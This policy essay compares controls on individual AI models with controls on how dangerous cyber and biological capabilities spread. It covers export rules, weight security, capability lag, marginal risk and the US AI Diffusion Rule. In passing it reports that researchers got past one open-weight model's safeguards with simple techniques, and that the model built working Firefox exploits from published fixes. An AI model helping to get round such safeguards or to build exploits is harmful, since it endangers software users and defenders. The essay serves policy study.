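# Combining controls on AI models with controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities

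## Controls on models and controls on how capabilities spread

Some AI models can help people break into computer systems, and some may be able to help people build biological weapons. Governments and AI developers can restrict individual models, for instance by testing them before release or keeping them private. They can also try to manage how the capabilities spread, with rules on access, downloads, computer chips and the materials an attacker would need. Most policies combine the two approaches, and events in 2026 showed why the combination matters.

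In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete, working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About four months after the announcement, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which is also good at this kind of work. The DeepLearning.AI news item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Z.ai then put the files online under a licence that lets anyone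 use and change them.

GLM-5.3 can do much, but not all, of the same work. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of the model with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, and 54.4% on a test of building exploits (working attacks on a known flaw), compared with 78.0%. The bigger difference may be in the models' safeguards against malicious use. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so that comparison deserves some caution.

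At its launch, Mythos Preview was a *frontier model*, meaning it was among the most capable models in existence at the time. Z.ai put GLM-5.3's *weights* online. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a model or its provider refuse, block or detect harmful use. A *dangerous capability* is an AI system's ability to do something, such as find and exploit unknown software flaws, that could materially help someone cause severe harm.

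A government or a board of directors can tell a developer what to do with a particular model, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but nobody owns a capability such as finding software flaws, which any sufficiently well-trained model may turn out to have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, records two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, both in April 2026 and in models from different companies: Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training. If so, a company that sets out to build a good programming model may also get a good hacking model. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back bound only Anthropic and its partners, so it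 did not restrict Z.ai.

Some people conclude from this that restricting any one model has little point. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, before GLM-5.3 existed. The argument seems right about the long run, but restrictions still seem useful in the months before then. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw in June, an attacker cannot exploit it in September, whatever model the attacker has downloaded by then.

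### Four points of control

People can intervene at four points: the model, access to it, the distribution of weights and computing power, and the things besides AI that an attacker or a target depends on.

The developer has the first chance to act. A *model-level control* is a measure applied to one identified model, such as testing before release, built-in safeguards, security of its weights or a decision not to release it. A government can also order a developer to take such measures. Some of them start before the model exists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A developer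 that withholds a model can still release it later but can never take back weights it has published, which is a fair reason to wait when the tests are unclear.

While the weights stay on a provider's servers, the provider decides who may send the model requests. An *access control* is a rule about who may use a hosted model and for what, enforced by identity checks, monitoring or licences. The Glasswing organisations are *trusted partners*, meaning vetted organisations that get access to a model before, or instead of, the public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor usage, limit how much anyone uses, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. Nearly all of this can be reversed within hours, so access is where mistakes do the least harm. A provider can restore access to an honest researcher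 it has locked out, although it cannot recall answers the model has already given. None of these controls work on a downloaded copy, because the new holder can remove the safeguards, build the model into other software and pass it on without the developer finding out.

A *distribution control* is a rule on the channels through which weights, hosting or computing power reach users. Those who can apply one are mostly organisations other than AI developers: platforms that host downloads, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, cloud companies that rent out servers, chip makers, and governments, which can bind all of these by law. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban on a dangerous open-weight model would work fairly well because ordinary companies get their models from firms that US law can reach, and the ban would push the model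 into the same underworld as stolen credit cards. The article concedes that this argument does not extend to offshore facilities. The concession seems larger than the article allows, since people who trade in stolen credit cards are among those a ban most needs to stop. Bengio and colleagues conclude more modestly that removing a model from hosting platforms is a real barrier for casual misusers but a weak one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere.

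Some also object that such rules make things worse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, with nothing else in place, moves the problem into less visible spaces and sends users to less transparent suppliers. Its evidence is indirect, such as the proliferation of compressed copies and users switching to foreign services, and relates more to where ordinary demand goes than to what attackers do. The paper recommends several layers of control at once, so its objection is to distribution controls used alone.

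The computing power needed to run large models makes distribution controls somewhat more effective, at least for a while. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (roughly, its weights), far too many for an ordinary laptop, so many users will have to rent servers. But *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. These controls can be reversed, since a government can repeal a chip rule and a platform can restore a deleted page, but neither can recall the copies people made before the controls took effect.

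The last point is furthest from the AI industry. A *downstream control* is a measure on what an attacker needs besides AI, or on the target's defences, such as screening DNA orders or patching software. Companies that make DNA to order, software makers, network operators and health agencies can all apply these controls. They work the same way whichever model the attacker has used, even after its weights have been released or leaked, but they can be too slow. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the gap between the day a software maker publishes a security fix and the day users receive it. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes for the Firefox browser and produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. If Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shortened that gap, attackers would have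 less time to use any such model, including those that nobody has trained yet.

Downstream measures are fairly easy to reverse, though there is seldom a reason to. It is harder to get anyone to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues point out that each organisation tends to invest too little because the benefits are spread so widely. They also found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks in particular. Many of the measures, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, were developed for older kinds of emergency.

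A *diffusion control* is a measure that slows or shapes the spread of a capability across models and users, regardless of which model has it. A limit on chip exports is one example. Access rules can be either model controls or diffusion controls. A customer list that restricts access to Mythos is a model control, while a law requiring identity checks for every model above some level of hacking skill would be a diffusion control. Strictly speaking, downstream controls do not slow the spread of capabilities, but for practical purposes they belong with diffusion controls because they also apply regardless of which model has the capability.

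### Four routes of spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so that more developers can do it by themselves.

Open release is quicker. One developer publishes its weights, and everyone else skips the cost of training altogether.

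*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. This requires only enough of the other model's outputs, which someone with an ordinary customer account may be able to collect.

Finally, someone can steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied. The weights are an attractive target because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and possible thieves range from amateur hackers to states. Intruders have already broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Security varies widely between developers. Some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and their own staff, while others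 have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Private firms also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

A stolen model would probably be more dangerous than an equally capable published one. A developer that plans to publish a model can first filter the training data and test how easily others can remove the safeguards. A thief gets a model whose developer assumed it would stay on guarded servers, and the thief has no reputation or licence to lose. A partial answer, listed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) among its measures against proliferation, is to build models that run only on specific hardware, so that leaked weights are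 hard to use elsewhere.

The routes also differ in speed. *Capability lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearance in open-weight models. For hacking, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry got a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The *adaptation buffer* is a related term for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. Someone who stole a model would have its capabilities immediately, while defenders would still believe they had half a year to prepare.

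### Marginal risk

The usual way to assess the harm of releasing one more model is to estimate its *marginal risk*, the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March 2026 that builds exploits about as well as GLM-5.3 later would. No downloadable model comes close at that time, so publishing the weights would give attackers a new capability, and the marginal risk is large. By September, the marginal risk of publishing the same weights is small, because any attacker who wants such a model can already download GLM-5.3.

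The actual baseline moved about this fast. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

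Each developer in such a series can truthfully claim to have added only a little risk, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these increments can compound into a large increase in total risk. If five releases in a row each made attacks 10% more likely to succeed, attacks would end up about 61% more likely to succeed than at the start, and no single release would stand out as the cause. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for one decision, but it works poorly for a whole policy unless someone also tracks the total.

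How much a release adds also depends on which models the baseline includes. Mythos 5 was available in June, but Anthropic restricts access to it and monitors its use. A criminal who cannot get an account, or who would lose it after the first suspicious request, cannot rely on Mythos 5, so a downloadable model of equal skill adds a great deal to what that person can do. A developer who defends an open release by pointing to equally capable closed models is therefore using the wrong baseline, unless the safeguards on those models do little to prevent misuse.

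Restricting a model also achieves the most while nothing comparable is freely available, and it achieves less each month as other developers catch up. Judging any particular restriction therefore requires dates and answers to three questions.

- What did control of the model achieve? It may have bought months of preparation, or only kept one company's product out of an attack that another company's product then made possible.
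- By which route did the capability spread, or by which could it have spread? Better locks on a data centre do nothing about a rival that trains its own model, and a limit on chip exports does not stop a download.
- What other control was needed, and was anyone in a position to apply it? For the Firefox attacks the answer was faster delivery of security fixes, which was in Mozilla's hands and not in Anthropic's or Z.ai's.

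## How long a dangerous capability can be kept scarce

How long attackers must wait for a model as good as a restricted one depends largely on the cost of training. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to develop models with existing capabilities, but the richest developers also move on to new capabilities. Pilz and colleagues, adapting an earlier argument about training data, explain why these two effects together give society some warning.

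### Two effects of cheaper training

In their model, hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance, meaning something one can measure directly, such as a model's error rate on test data. If a developer invests *i* dollars, its performance *p* is

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

where *f_h* gives the number of operations the money buys and *f_a* gives the performance those operations yield. Both improve with time. AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months. Actual prices fell about that fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3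 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

The *access effect* is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys more performance over time, so the actor with the largest budget keeps reaching new levels of performance first. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an imaginary "Capability X" and three actors, a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond X and may have found another dangerous capability that the other two will reach later.

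A few well-funded companies will usually discover a dangerous capability before any criminal could train a model that has it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between its discovery and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period", which is much the same idea as the adaptation buffer. During this period, a government needs to deal with only a handful of companies. It can require them to test their models and share what they find, and it can pay them to use those models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

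This warning can fail in several ways. Capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance rises smoothly, so a developer that does not test thoroughly may learn about one only after its customers do. Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Having the best model also does not guarantee a defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker model.

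The leaders can also run out of room to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little, and everyone else has caught up. If some kind of hacking has a similar limit, defenders with the best models will eventually lose their advantage over attackers with ordinary ones, although the defenders could still run many more copies of their models.

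Two trends have lengthened the leaders' advantage. AI companies' spending on computing rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms, and those firms have become reluctant to publish their methods. But the basic model also assumes that people can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. This assumption matters more than the others, and Pilz and colleagues drop it later in their paper.

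### When enforcement becomes too expensive

The access effect shows that a capability will spread, but not when a government will no longer be able to contain it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, offers a simple economic framework for analysing when that happens.

An actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. A criminal group that expects to earn $2 million with a hacking model will pay $1 million for it, but not $10 million. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, even if nobody's motives have changed. The authorities will tolerate access by only some actors, perhaps banks and hospitals that they have vetted, so enforcement has to hold back a growing number of others who want the capability. Eventually this may cost more than the authorities can sustain,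 so a control can weaken even if the law does not change.

Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The logic of the framework suggests these conditions, though the wording is a reconstruction and not Sytsma's own: the cost of the capability keeps falling, demand grows beyond the access the authorities will tolerate, and enforcement comes to require more resources than they have. Governments can do little about the first, because a worldwide industry has good commercial reasons to produce better chips and algorithms. They can slow the second by making the capability more expensive to acquire, for example through export controls or rules on cloud computing. They can slow the third by finding enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows.

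Making a capability more expensive stops only the actors who would have paid the old price but won't pay the new one, and only until costs fall enough to offset the increase. If the price of a hacking model rises from $20 million to $80 million, a large state willing to pay a billion dollars will hardly notice. Nor will the increase affect a hobbyist who could not have paid $20 million, at least for now.

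There is some evidence that the number of capable actors grows quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that about four years after GPT-3 appeared, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had used. This growth partly reflects larger budgets as well as lower costs, but inspectors would have had to cover all 29 organisations whatever the cause.

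Each actor also becomes harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how countries could enforce an international agreement that limits AI by the amount of computing involved. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less computing, so the legal threshold must fall to keep covering it. As hardware improves, the same amount of computing fits into a smaller building. New training methods also let people spread the work across scattered machines with slow connections, or even consumer graphics cards. According to the paper, detecting hidden computing capacity is the task most likely to fail as the threshold falls. That seems right, since inspectors can spot a data centre the size of several football pitches in satellite images, but not a few racks in an office basement.

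### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $100 million when it first appears, and that the cost halves every 8 months. These figures are invented, though the rate of decline is a little slower than the prices in Pilz and colleagues' examples. If *C* is the initial cost, *B* is an actor's budget and *h* is the halving time, the actor must wait

*t = h × log₂(C / B)*

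An actor with $50 million waits 8 months, one with $10 million about 27 months, and one with $1 million about 53 months.

Suppose a government introduces a control, such as a limit on chip exports, that quadruples the cost of the capability for everyone it covers. This undoes two halvings, so each of these actors waits another 16 months, and the one with $1 million now waits about 69 months in total. The added delay depends only on the strength of the control and how fast the cost falls, so it is the same for rich and poor actors. If costs halved every 4 months instead, the same control would add only 8 months. Long delays are very hard to achieve this way, because adding five years at the original rate would require multiplying the cost by about 180.

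The same numbers show why Sytsma cares about how enforcement costs grow. Suppose 10 unwelcome actors can afford the capability at the start, each halving of its cost doubles their number, and an enforcement agency can afford to watch 40. With no other measures, the agency reaches its limit in month 16. If the control on chips quadruples the cost of the capability, the agency reaches its limit in month 32. Without the chip control, it would also reach its limit in month 32 if it used an enforcement method whose cost only doubled each time the number of actors quadrupled. With both measures, it would reach its limit in month 48.

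An open-weight release ends the wait much sooner. By month 12, the cost of training a model with the capability has fallen to about $35 million. Suppose a company that the export control does not reach spends that much to train one, then publishes the weights. The actor with $1 million can now download the model in month 12 and pay only for the computers to run it. That is about 41 months before it could have trained its own model without the control, and 57 months before it could have done so with the control. The control did not delay this actor at all, although it may still slow down people who want to train something better.

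An actor can use whichever route is easiest, so even a strong control on training does little once another route is open. The short lag that AISI measured for hacking suggests that how long a capability stays scarce usually depends on when some capable developer publishes a model that has it, rather than on when an attacker can afford a training run. Theft or distillation could similarly shorten the wait.

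Withholding a model's weights delays some actors more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares privileged actors, such as well-funded organisations, with actors who have few resources. Suppose a well-funded intelligence agency has a 90% chance of obtaining an equivalent model elsewhere within a year, and a small group has a 20% chance. Publishing the weights raises both to 100%, adding 10 percentage points for the agency and 80 for the small group. Withholding them therefore preserves the agency's 70-point advantage, if the model is equally useful to both. The small group could be a gang of extortionists or the technical staff of a rural hospital. Publication would narrow the gap between weak and strong actors, but the paper warns that it could also raise the total risk. Which effect matters more depends on how well each actor turns the capability into harm or protection.

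### How hard to try

The strongest advocates of scarcity are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states, much as governments have tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They call this *nonproliferation*.

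Hendrycks and colleagues would decide whether to restrict a technology by asking who benefits when both attackers and defenders have it. They would let it spread if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and the harm could be catastrophic. They regard other cases as debatable. They place biological weapons firmly among the technologies to restrict, because a pathogen copies itself and can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment. They would also restrict the means to attack power grids and water systems, which suffer from "patch lag". Operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt the service, or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this is much less of a problem for software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

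Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, model weights and access to hosted models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, inspect the sites that hold them and perhaps require chips that check their own location and switch off if smuggled. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and countries would agree never to release the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist. Companies that host models would add safeguards and check the identity of customers who want access to hazardous knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that these controls would stop the most capable states. They think that securing weights against a superpower would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

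In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that the nuclear comparison gets weaker over time because the computing power needed for a given AI task keeps falling. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner compares this to an imaginary small nuclear weapon that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

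Policy can aim at the frontier, wherever it happens to be, or at a fixed level of capability. A government can keep track of what the largest developers are doing by watching a small number of very large data centres. But to stop anyone from getting help with a smallpox virus, it has to control a fixed capability, which becomes cheaper every year. Toner therefore thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement, but fairly realistic for limiting how many countries or companies can train frontier models. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues say that rules based on relative performance may remain workable after rules based on absolute performance have begun to apply to individual citizens.

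Hendrycks and colleagues note a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its results on standard tests, and conclude that restricting chips will substantially limit what rogue actors can do. This does not answer Toner, because although more computing makes a better model, the same amount of computing also makes a better model next year than it does today. Their parallel with uranium is also weak, because model weights, unlike chips, are not physical. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

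The proposal to keep virologist models closed holds up better against this criticism than the proposal to track chips. In the illustration, the actor with $1 million had to wait 53 months if nobody published and 12 months if somebody did. The extra 41 months would be worth having, even though they end. But every developer able to train such a model has to hold back, and the access effect keeps adding developers. Five companies in two countries could plausibly agree to this, but it is hard to picture several hundred companies in forty countries doing so.

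### Using the time

Toner would use the delay to prepare rather than try to make it permanent. During the adaptation buffer, defenders can see from frontier models what attackers will soon be able to do. For hacking, preparation might include training the people who run critical infrastructure, improving defensive software and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, Toner mentions screening DNA orders, researching broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection, but says experts should choose the actual measures.

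Delaying the spread of the capability or predicting its arrival earlier would make this buffer longer. Toner supports limited restrictions to delay the spread, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while before comparable models become openly available. To help with prediction, a company might test how much its model helps novices with laboratory work and give the authorities a clear forecast before the model is good enough to be dangerous. Toner judged that forecasts about models helping novices create known pathogens were already clear enough to start work on defences.

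The buffer may be too short for defenders to prepare. If a water company cannot replace its control software in ten years, six months' notice will not be enough. Patch lag therefore counts against Toner's argument as much as it supports that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Toner concedes both points, and is pessimistic about how society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years alongside other upheavals. The reply is that permanent restriction would not work either, so a short buffer is a reason to start preparing earlier rather than to rely on restriction. The argument also allows for stricter temporary measures where preparation is slow. Toner limits it to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help if humans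 lost control of an AI system.

Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation more systematically. *Capability-modifying interventions* affect which capabilities exist and who can get them. *Adaptation* reduces the harm from a capability, taking its spread as given, and largely corresponds to downstream control. They compare the first to cutting carbon emissions and the second to building flood defences. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying interventions work on the first two stages, and adaptation works on the other three.

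A criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The company can help *avoid* the attack by making employees' contact details harder to find, and the state can help by making punishment more likely. The company can *defend* itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, a *remedy* such as planting false documents among the real ones can limit the damage. For an attack on a power grid, the equivalent measures could be international agreements on prosecution, AI tools for defence, and spare equipment with plans for rapid repair.

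Adaptation also allows wider access to useful capabilities, including through open-weight models, because a society that has adapted can cope with misuse. A restriction such as removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who want to fight disease. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse trade-off.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, so it does not have to handle every threat alone. Remedies, for example, are of limited use if the initial harm is a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues do not say how much society should spend on each kind of measure or whether any particular measure works, and they explicitly make no claims about the merits of their examples. But their argument requires only that restrictions become less effective as developers multiply and that well-chosen preparations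 reduce the resulting damage, and both seem likely.

### The price of stronger intervention

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are the most sceptical of restrictions. In an earlier essay, they argued that AI is a "normal" technology and that society can manage its risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their 2026 essay, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary state action.

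They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has: it acts on harms that are anticipated but not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures. More extraordinary interventions need stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. By this standard, they consider American export controls on chips modest. They also accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. Their main objection is to a serious attempt at lasting nonproliferation, which they think would require the state to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable hosted ones. They ask advocates of nonproliferation to say in advance at what point they would stop adding restrictions.

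Kapoor and Narayanan also think that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more if it did. The illustration gives this some support. If a new method cut the cost of training by a factor of four overnight, it would cancel all 16 months that the export control had added, but it would not undo the repair of a flaw. Stronger defences could still fail, but one such discovery would be less likely to defeat all of them.

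Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical evidence mostly from computing. Software makers dealt with early internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and delivering repairs faster. Nobody restricted access to computers in response. Automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, they became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could for a time take down major shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

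The American government's attempt to control encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the government restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping. *how powerful ai gets cheap*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, covers the same history but emphasises cost. During the Second World War the US Navy paid $50,000 each for its code-breaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. Independent researchers published a strong method of encryption in the late 1970s, but ordinary people could not run it until home computers became powerful enough in the early 1990s, after which control was hopeless.

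The post draws the opposite lesson from this history. Losing control of encryption turned out well because encryption mainly protects people. If cheap computers had instead made it easy to break everyone's codes, the government would have been right to attempt control, and its failure would have been a disaster. The author expects AI to make some very destructive weapons cheap to design, doubts that defences could keep up, and therefore hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to stop the spread. This is a good objection to using encryption as a precedent for biology. It is less persuasive for hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws and the outcome depends on who repairs or exploits them first.

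Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a biological attack takes much more than information. Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and governments can act on each of these now. Sytsma reaches a similar conclusion from economics, that the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm may stay scarce after the models become common. How reassuring this is depends on whether the inputs do stay scarce, and that is partly a matter of laboratory technology rather than AI.

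A more damaging objection to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a policy of resilience relies on the government doing something it has repeatedly failed to do. Their own essay explains that governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is not very good at. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier because the president can often impose them alone. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the failure needs fixing anyway, and that a government that does not fix it will end up resorting to restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. This warning is fair, but it offers little help if the government stays as it is for the next two years.

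Restrictions could also make the failure worse. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable systems, while giving more power to a few companies and agencies. This is possible, but restriction and repair can also support each other, as they did in Project Glasswing.

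The practical disagreement is narrower than these works' titles imply. Toner welcomes some delay, Bernardi and colleagues want both restrictions and adaptation, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a determined superpower could obtain model weights. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Hendrycks and colleagues also mention screening DNA orders approvingly, while Bernardi and colleagues recommend limiting access to key resources more generally.

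Hendrycks and colleagues differ most from Kapoor and Narayanan over what to do when a dangerous capability is about to become widely available and the defences are not ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would tighten the restrictions, at least for biology, and their ban on publishing expert virologist models partly meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for a clear stopping point. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect people to get around the ban within months and would put the effort into laboratories, suppliers and hospitals. If the ban would hold for several years, it seems worth the research it would hinder, because vaccines and detection systems take years to build. If it would hold for only six months, its value depends almost entirely on whether work on those defences has already begun.

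## The 2025 US rule on chips and model weights

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the American government put controls on chips and model weights into a single regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hinder Chinese military and intelligence services. The new rule covered the whole world because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

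The bureau expected advanced AI to spread beyond a few countries eventually. It wanted the best model weights and the largest clusters of chips to spread in stages, so that people could first study the risks of each generation of models and develop protections. In effect, it was trying to use export licences to create an adaptation buffer.

### How the rule worked

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. It measured chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), a score for computing speed, and covered any chip that scored at least 4,800, along with some slower ones. The regulatory text, which an online archive reproduces as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treated buyers differently depending on where they were based:

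- The United States and 18 allies, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan: companies with headquarters in these countries could obtain chips there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China: the bureau would normally refuse a licence.
- Everywhere else, including Brazil, Poland and Singapore: each country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 100,000 if the country's government gave the United States certain assurances.

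The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bureau would normally refuse to license the export of such weights to a company based outside the United States and the 18 allies. American and allied companies could store them in sufficiently secure buildings in most of the world. The licence requirement also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law.

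Companies that wanted more chips than the quotas allowed could apply to become *validated end users*. This meant accepting conditions on the ownership, staffing, security and use of their data centres.

### A data centre in Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian company wanted 70,000 high-end chips in 2025 for a data centre near São Paulo. Each chip counts for about 15,800 TPP (total processing performance) by Perkins Coie's conversion.

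The company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, after signing a short certification. At that rate, it would take 41 years to import the 70,000 chips it needs to fill the building. It could instead apply for an ordinary licence, which the bureau would lean towards approving until Brazil reached its quota, and would refuse after that. The basic quota of 50,000 chips is too small even if nobody else in Brazil buys any. If the Brazilian government gave assurances and the quota doubled, the company could import all 70,000 only if other Brazilian buyers took no more than 30,000 between them.

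A company that wanted to put chips in Brazil would probably do better to become a validated end user. Each validated company had its own allowance in each country, separate from the national quota. This allowance rose from about 40,000 chips at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027, and it would cover 70,000 chips from July 2025. But the US and Brazilian governments would need an arrangement with each other. Under the text in AGORA, the company would also normally have to give the bureau a list of its customers and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from China. It would have to explain how it could prove that the chips were still in Brazil, for instance by timing how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

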